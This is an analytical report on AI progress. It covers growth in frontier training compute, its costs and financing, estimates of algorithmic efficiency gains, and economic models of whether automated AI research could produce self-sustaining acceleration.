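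Growth in training compute looks steadier now than it did at the time. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have projected growth of 3x to 7x a year. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020, those rates imply that the largest model of March 2023 would use between 7 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵.

### Chips, running time and money

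The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Each year since 2018, Epoch AI found, the largest runs have used 1.69 times as many chips, the chips have been 1.41 times as fast and the runs have lasted 1.53 times as long. A developer who trained on 10,000 chips for 60 days would, a year later, train on 16,900 faster chips for 92 days:

1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6

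Epoch AI's direct estimate of compute growth is higher, at 4.2x a year, because Epoch does not know all three numbers for every model. For the models where it does, the product of the three numbers grew 4.3x a year.

The same growth also splits into money and prices. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016, with a margin of error from 2.0x to 3.1x. This cost already includes the longer runs, since a developer pays for every day on every chip. The computing power that a dollar buys has improved by about 30% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Together they give

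2.4 × 1.3 ≈ 3.1

which is below 4.2, although the top of Cottier's range would give 4.0. On these figures, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. If training budgets froze, compute would grow by only 30% a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 26 years.

Developers can't keep extending training runs for much longer. If run length grows 1.53x a year, a 60-day run becomes almost 11 months long after four years. A competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods, so at some point a long run is out of date before it ends. Epoch AI expects this limit could slow the growth of compute after 2027. To keep compute growing at the same rate without longer runs, developers would have to multiply the number of chips by 2.6 each year instead of 1.69.

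### What outsiders know about recent models

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely publish how much compute they used to train them. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A year of growth at 4–5x would have produced a run of 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone did one. Todd inferred that Anthropic's Mythos model might be five times larger than its predecessor because it cost about five times as much to use. That is weak evidence, since a company can also charge more for a better model.

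A company's total compute is easier to estimate. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to the equivalent of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. By this measure, OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year.

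These figures are close to the old trend but are weak evidence about individual models. A company's total includes compute for serving customers and running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI could have doubled its largest run or made it eight times larger without visibly changing the total.

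### Filed, leaked and reported figures

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned public share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reported revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Spending on compute and infrastructure rose almost fourfold, to $8.95 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which is mostly an accounting effect. Investors held notes exchangeable for shares, and as the company's value rose, $72.4 billion of the increase in the notes' value counted as a loss.

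OpenAI has not filed a public prospectus. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made the company's audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Several other widely quoted figures are less well sourced.

| Figure | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company filing |
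| Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of July 2026 | $65 billion | Press report, unnamed source |
| OpenAI's revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI's costs, 2025 | $34 billion | Audited accounts, leaked |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI's compute spending, 2026 | $50 billion | Forecast in testimony by its president |
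| OpenAI's power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | Company statement |
| Anthropic's power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | Estimate in an internal OpenAI memo |

US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but half-year figures need not be audited. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so it is much higher than actual revenue in a fast-growing company. The filing makes the press reports about Anthropic more credible. They put its run rate at $30 billion at the end of March and around $45 billion in May, and the filing's revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June is equivalent to $46 billion a year.

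Most of the money for chips and buildings comes from the large technology companies that rent out computing power. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put their spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and gave an expected total of over $1 trillion for 2027. Not all of this buys compute for frontier models. Google and Meta, for example, also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

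### Better models bring in money

Investment in compute is partly a response to what the models can do. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, the company's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that something similar happened in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many more customers to pay for them. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. These totals are not quite consistent because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

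Customers would apparently buy more compute if more were available. Epoch AI cites an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about 10x a year and supply 3–4x. The price of renting a chip normally falls by around 30% a year, but Todd notes that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

Revenue pays for more compute, which makes better models possible. Since 2023, compute spending has grown 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This economic feedback loop is slow because a company needs months or years to turn revenue into a working data centre.

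Investors shorten the delay by paying in advance. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Compute therefore depends on investors' expectations of future models as well as on revenue from current ones.

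### How much revenue covers

Anthropic's revenue covers its current costs, but its compute commitments make sense only if revenue keeps multiplying. It made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, from April to June, and spent 55% of its revenue on compute over the half-year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, which is 17 years of revenue at the April to June rate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Mowshowitz also notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

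OpenAI depends more on expectations, even for its current spending. Its 2025 revenue covered 38% of its costs, and the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026 was more than its annualised revenue in the middle of that year.

You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI brings in nearly $200 billion a year. Total AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, about five times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because chips and buildings last several years and some of them serve other businesses. Spread over five years, $1 trillion of equipment costs $200 billion a year, which is about equal to the revenue and leaves nothing for electricity, salaries or equipment bought in other years.

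### Power, memory and capital

AI data centres worldwide draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If OpenAI kept tripling its power capacity, it would need 51 GW by the end of 2028, on the scale of the whole industry today. The shortage is often of sites with a grid connection and permits rather than of electricity itself. Anthropic's data-centre supplier, Fluidstack, works with several developers at five sites partly to avoid waiting for any one of them.

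High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A memory shortage would therefore raise the price of compute more now than it would have two years ago. Chip production was still growing in late 2026, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025.

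Whether capital will limit growth is harder to assess. Epoch AI argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders in Anthropic's deals put up about five times the company's annual revenue. However, Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip loans and Google supports the loans for the buildings, and both companies profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Investors lent only $4.5 billion without such support, and they charged 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, although they are also repaid last. The deals show that large suppliers are willing to take the risk, but they are weaker evidence that others would.

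The suppliers are also running short of their own money. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. By October, investors were uneasy about debt-funded AI spending, and some had lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Anthropic's share sale could still raise as much as $100 billion.

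The size of the economy sets a firmer limit on growth. OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can outgrow the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% and grow 4x a year while the world total grows 3x end up with about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023.

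For total compute to keep growing 4x a year, spending would have to grow 3.1x a year, since chips improve by only 30% a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of world output. This could happen only if AI made the economy grow much faster.

### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown would delay longer time horizons. They assume that the horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute E:

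Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that proportional improvements become harder to find as methods get better. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiment compute both grow at the rate g, then

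growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. Growth in the horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute, provided that γ is constant. Because these are logarithmic growth rates, going from 4x a year to 2x halves g and doubles the time that each doubling of the horizon takes.

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each set of results, though the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They then applied the rule to OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under this projection, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of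 the time is delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

The dates are already doubtful, because they extend the trend of 2019–2025 and horizons have grown faster since. The faster growth also counts against the rule itself, because developers' total compute has not grown at anywhere near twice its earlier rate. Something else, such as reinforcement learning, must have contributed. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not research labour, limits the development of better methods, which rules out self-sustaining acceleration. In an appendix they add labour to the model, and a compute slowdown then matters less if the supply of labour keeps growing. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), forecast a milder slowdown from compute limits, partly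 offset by more investment in algorithms.

The table applies the proportional rule and the ECI slope of 15 points per tenfold increase to several rates of compute growth.

| Compute growth per year | Corresponding situation | ECI points per year from compute | Time per doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | OpenAI, 2023–2025 | 9.0 | 1 (baseline) |
| 3.3x | OpenAI's plans to the end of 2027 | 7.8 | 1.2 times as long |
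| 2.2x | Spending up 70% a year | 5.1 | 1.8 times as long |
| 1.3x | Frozen training budgets | 1.7 | 5.3 times as long |

The second row assumes that OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12 GW. A slowdown of that size in 2027 would be hard to notice in the capability data. If spending keeps growing at its recent pace, the third row is a more serious prospect for the end of the decade, once the leading companies have taken most of the world's compute. Even if capital spending stayed constant, compute would not stop growing immediately, because each year's new chips would add to those already running.

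## Algorithmic progress

Slower growth in compute would matter less if developers kept finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, offers a simple way to measure how fast they do this. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If training compute fell by the same factor, algorithmic efficiency grew each year by

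700^(1/7) ≈ 2.5

which means it doubled about every nine months.

Training time also falls when chips get faster, so some of the 700 may be due to hardware. Willison (2026) quotes a similar comparison in dollars by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run took a week and cost about $43,000. Karpathy's nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after three hours of training that cost about $73. That is 600 times cheaper, or again about 2.5x a year, but some of the drop comes from cheaper computing. If a dollar bought 30% more computing power each year, the recent rate that Epoch AI reports, hardware accounts for a factor of about 6 and better methods for a factor of about 95, or 1.9x a year.

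### Adding time to a scaling law

GPT-2 is only one model. To estimate a general rate, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra tokens, which grow exponentially with the publication date:

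N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The rates a and b say how fast new methods stretch each parameter and each token. Putting these quantities into the formula in place of N and D gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−αa(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−βb(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so better methods raise effective compute at the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data (a + b). In the statistical model that Ho and colleagues preferred, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, or grows 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. At 2.7x a year, a language model from 2022 would need about a seventh as much compute as one from 2020 to reach the same loss.

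The 95% confidence interval for the time it takes the compute needed for a given performance to halve runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 6.3x to 1.8x reduction a year. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a wider range, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The estimate is uncertain mainly because developers adopted better methods and larger compute budgets in the same years. The data contain few large models with old methods, so a fit that attributes more of the improvement to compute matches the data about as well as one that attributes more to methods. The fit also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text.

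Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) also points out a possible bias. Developers with weaker methods may make up for them by training on more text. Extra text would then appear to help less than it does, and the fit would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. The data exponent in Ho's fit is around 0.04, about a ninth of the value in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Because the estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, Whitfill's first rough estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstated progress by a factor of nine, which would mean a doubling time of over six years.

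A factor of nine is probably too much. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss out of most versions of their formula. This makes the exponents smaller, but it should also shrink the time trend, so the ratio should stay about the same. They report that including the irreducible loss made no practical difference to the doubling time. Kaplan's data exponent, also fitted without an irreducible loss, is only a little more than twice Ho's.

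Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it accounts for somewhat under two thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues found no model in their data that matched an older model's performance with even 10,000 times less compute. They also tested whether progress had sped up by fitting separate rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Only the split at 2017 showed a large difference, and the data were too sparse to detect a smaller change.

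### Why later estimates are higher

Pretraining loss doesn't capture much of what developers have improved since 2023, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress across all methods is about 3.5x a year, using their model of how METR's time horizon depends on compute and algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of 10x a year, also for all methods.

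In the study behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues measured progress by benchmark scores instead and arrived at about 6x a year, with a very wide range. A rough calculation from their other results shows where such a number comes from. The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, while ten times more compute added 0.39 units within a generation of LLaMA models. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of

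10^(0.55/0.39) ≈ 26

each year. Training compute grew 4–5x a year, which leaves 5–6x for better methods. But the slope varied between LLaMA generations, and the highest and lowest values give anything from about 3x to over 20x. Direct comparisons between individual models did not narrow the range. For a fixed amount of compute, capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year. At the LLaMA rate, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by anything from 1.8 to more than 10,000.

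The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how fast the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition had fallen. For 60% accuracy it halved every 7.7 months, but for 88% accuracy it halved every three weeks. Only the newest models could reach the higher accuracy, and the first model to reach a new level rarely does so with the least compute possible.

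This helps explain the highest estimate, 16x to 60x a year, from a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The estimate is for catching up with a capability that some model has already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable and can train on the better model's answers. Neither advantage helps anyone reach a capability for the first time, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to how fast the best models will improve.

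| Estimate | What it measures | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Willison, quoting Karpathy | Cost of matching GPT-2, adjusted here for cheaper hardware | 1.9x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute needed for a given pretraining loss | about 3x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All methods, based on the time horizon | about 3.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute needed for a given benchmark capability | about 6x |
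| Ho, 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | All methods | 10x |
| MIRI group | Catching up with a capability already reached | 16–60x |

Agreement between estimates can be misleading for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists three similar estimates: the 2024 figure of a halving every eight months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x a year, and a figure of about 3x a year from "The Price of Progress". The last is based on the falling price of running open models, after subtracting the fall in hardware prices, but a method that makes a model cheaper to run doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to train.

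### Looking for the individual improvements

If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to find the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for them using ablations, experiments that replace one component of a modern system with its predecessor. They measured how much more compute a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach the same loss without each improvement.

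| Improvement | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| AdamW optimizer instead of simple gradient descent | 1.87x |
| Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Newer way of encoding the position of each token | 1.44x |
| Newer activation function (the step that makes a layer nonlinear) | 1.17x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of four changes made since 2017 gives 3.43x, but reversing all four together showed a combined gain of only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work best with each other, so a single old component does more harm in a new network than it did in its original one.

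They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017. At this small scale, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute. From other studies, they estimated that improvements they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. One of these, the mixture of experts, passes each token through only part of the network and saves up to about half the compute. The total came to under 100x from 2012 to 2023, or at most 1.5x a year.

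### Gains that grow with compute

Small models turned out to be the wrong place to look for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a power law to each, with an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its advantage grows with scale. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's gives

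C_LSTM / C_transformer ≈ 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ × C_transformer^0.388

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

| Transformer's compute | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ | 220 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 1,300 times as much |
| 10²³ | 7,900 times as much |

A transformer built with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of a modern transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in exponent between optimizers. The switch from LSTMs to transformers was thus an exception, since better methods usually have little effect on the exponent.

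The other gain that depends on scale comes from Chinchilla's more even split of compute between model size and training text. It made little difference to small models, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of nearly 10x at 2 × 10²³ operations. They used the published Chinchilla values, but the refitted values give only about 5x. Using the refitted values would leave their total unchanged and attribute more of it to the transformer.

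At 2 × 10²³ training operations, taken as the 2025 frontier although the largest runs used far more, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM is 21,400x. The switch to transformers accounts for 846x and Chinchilla's split for nearly 10x. Together they make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. All the other improvements measured or estimated contribute about 2.5x. Ho's 2024 study estimated the transformer's contribution at only 7x, but its formula assumed that transformers lower the loss by the same percentage at every scale.

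For 2012 to 2023, the main text of Gundlach's paper gives a total of 6,930x, or 2.2x a year, while its sensitivity analysis starts from 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as 2.5x a year at the frontier and 1.5x at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with Ho's 22,000x and conclude that only a factor of about 3 remains unexplained. But Ho's total covers nine years rather than eleven. Ho's yearly rate is 3.0x, compared with Gundlach's 2.2x, and that difference compounds to a much larger gap over the same period.

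The extrapolation is also very long. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth of the frontier budget. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or from 1.8x to 2.6x a year. They also note that researchers spent years learning to scale transformers well and made no comparable effort for LSTMs. Better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, which would shrink the gap. Cunningham and colleagues say the study proves "conclusively" that past progress favoured large scales, which is too strong for experiments this small. Still, the gap between LSTMs and transformers grew within the tested range, from 6 times at a loss of 5.3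 nats to 26 times at 4.4.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing

When the gains from an algorithm depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without any new ideas. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with steadily more compute, the transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, even though it is no more efficient than the previous year's transformer. This apparent progress comes entirely from increased spending on compute and would end if spending stopped growing.

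Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two formulas, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Under the usual assumption, capability is A × T. With both at 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 on the same chips raises it to 10,000. In the extreme opposite case, capability is

min(A, T) × T

With A and compute both at 10, capability is again 100, but raising A to 1,000 has no effect until compute grows too. If AI worked this way, automated researchers could invent far better algorithms and gain almost nothing from them until someone built more data centres.

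Past progress was probably less extreme than that. A method that works better at larger scale can still be valuable at the scale developers have already reached. If compute had been frozen at 10²³ operations while everyone still used LSTMs, inventing the transformer would have immediately brought a 7,900x gain. Under a freeze, researchers could still find better methods for the compute they have, but the gains from existing methods would stop growing, and methods that only work at larger scales would be useless.

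The falling cost of matching GPT-2 is good evidence that progress can happen without more compute. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs accounts for none of the improvement since 2019. By Gundlach's formulas, the changes to the transformer since 2017, mixture of experts and Chinchilla's split between model size and training data would together save roughly a factor of 5 at about GPT-2's scale. The adjusted figure from Karpathy's comparison is 95, so another factor of about 20 must come from elsewhere, perhaps better training text, newer optimizers and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. They cite one study that found a tenfold gain from a carefully selected dataset, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

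Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines a contest to train a small model as fast as possible, using entries from 2024 to 2026. Nearly all the models were about the same size. Running the same operations faster, such as through more efficient code, contributed only about a 1.1x speedup over that period. Almost all the rest of the reduction in training time came from using fewer operations, so contestants did improve algorithmic efficiency at small scale.

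These gains may not carry over to the largest models. Mohri and colleagues found, for example, that better-filtered text helps less as compute grows. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues could not determine whether progress depends on scale, because they did not have enough starting models spread over a wide range of compute.

Past methods may also have favoured large scales because developers were looking for methods that work well at those scales. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company expecting far more compute next year has little reason to work on small training runs, and that a company without enough compute could not test a method meant for large ones. If compute were fixed, human or automated researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit the amount available, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but no leading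 developer has had to work with fixed compute for long, so there is no direct evidence of how fast developers would progress under that limit.

If compute stopped growing, the pace of AI progress would depend heavily on which of these rates is right. At the slope of 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold increase in effective compute, efficiency gains of 1.5x a year would raise the ECI by 2.6 points a year. Gains of 1.9x, as in the adjusted GPT-2 comparison, would raise it by 4.2 points, and gains of 2.5x by 6 points. In each case, developers would lose the 10.5 points a year that come from growing compute fivefold each year.

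## When feedback would sustain acceleration

If compute stopped growing, AI would improve only as fast as researchers found better methods. That pace might itself rise once AI systems did the research, and this possibility is the basis of the best-known argument for runaway progress. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument has four steps:

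1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Steps 1 to 3 are plausible, and repeating them gives a series of ever better machines. But step 4 is about speed, so whether it follows depends on how long each machine takes to design the next. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, and the first takes 12 months to design the second. If each design requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next designs take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. If each requires three times as much work, the next designs take 18, 27 and 40.5 months, so progress slows down even though every machine is better than the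 last.

Good's argument therefore also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection and use a standard economic model to state this premise precisely.

### A model of research

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles I. Jones made technological progress depend on the amount of research and on the level that technology has already reached. Models of this kind can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour, the model is

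dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which researchers add new efficiency. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in each other's way or duplicate work. β measures how quickly proportional improvements become harder to find, as in the similar equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for experiment compute.

With a fixed number of researchers, everything depends on the elasticity of new progress with respect to existing efficiency. Call it ε. In this model it is 1 − β. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

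growth rate of A = k × A^(ε−1)

where k is a constant set by the size of the team. There are three possibilities:

- If ε is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. Methods keep getting better, but ever more slowly.
- If ε is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same and efficiency grows exponentially.
- If ε is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

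The time needed to double efficiency follows from integrating the equation from A to 2A:

doubling time = ∫ dA/(k × A^ε) ∝ A^(1−ε)

Each doubling starts at twice the efficiency of the one before, so it takes 2^(1−ε) times as long, where ε is the elasticity. That factor is 1.32 for an elasticity of 0.6 and 0.87 for an elasticity of 1.2. In the table, the first doubling takes 8 months.

| Elasticity | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 4th doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
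|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10.6 months | 13.9 months | 18.4 months | 31 years |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 7.0 months | 6.1 months | 5.3 months | 3.9 years |

With an elasticity of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so even infinitely many doublings take a finite time:

8 / (1 − 0.8706) ≈ 62 months

Efficiency in the model then becomes infinite after a little over five years. This result comes from an equation that assumes the elasticity never changes, so it should not be read as a forecast. By month 61, efficiency in the model has doubled 30 times, a gain of about a billionfold. Training a model as good as Chinchilla would then take about as many operations as Chinchilla needs to write 4,000 tokens. The thirtieth doubling would take four days, while large training runs currently last months. Long before that point, the elasticity would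 have to fall below 1. An elasticity of 1.2 today implies that progress is speeding up now, but it doesn't determine how long that will continue.

Human population growth is a real example of feedback causing acceleration. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists the population's successive doubling times, starting from 200 million people, as about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it. But the population has grown by only about a third since 2000, and another doubling within 40 years is unlikely. Forethought expects all accelerating growth to level off eventually, following an S-curve.

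Elasticities just above and just below 1 are also hard to tell apart for years, so crossing that threshold would not by itself produce a visible break in any chart. Ten doublings take 94 months at an elasticity of 0.95 and 69 months at 1.05.

Human research alone has stayed below the threshold in traditional industries and, according to studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in software and AI algorithms.

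### AI as a researcher

AI assistance adds another route from existing efficiency to new progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes it in two parts: better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces still better AI systems. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency and training compute together determine capability, and capability helps to produce new methods. They call this the core feedback loop. Its strength, the product of the elasticities along it, adds to that of the self-loop, the direct effect of existing efficiency on further progress that Jones's model already contains. With compute and human labour fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

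self-loop + core loop > 1

For example, if the self-loop is 0.6, the core loop has to be stronger than 0.4 to sustain acceleration. It would be 0.5 if 1% more efficiency raised capability by 1%, and 1% more capability raised the output of new methods by 0.5%. The total would then be 1.1, and each doubling would take 7% less time than the last.

Nobody has measured the core loop directly. Researchers can approach it through history, however, if they assume that AI research effort will run into the same diminishing returns as human effort did. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and the amount they do rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, because better methods provide more or better AI researchers on the same chips. A then takes the place of L in Jones's equation:

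dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever the return to research, λ/β (often written r), is above 1. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this calculation as the conventional way to infer from past growth whether the loop would explode.

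The return to research is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With a return of 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/0.7), or 2.7, times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so the next one takes 2.7/2 times as long, or 35% longer.

| Return to research | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
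|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 1.35x |
| 1 | 2x | 1x |
| 1.2 | 1.8x | 0.89x |
| 2 | 1.4x | 0.71x |

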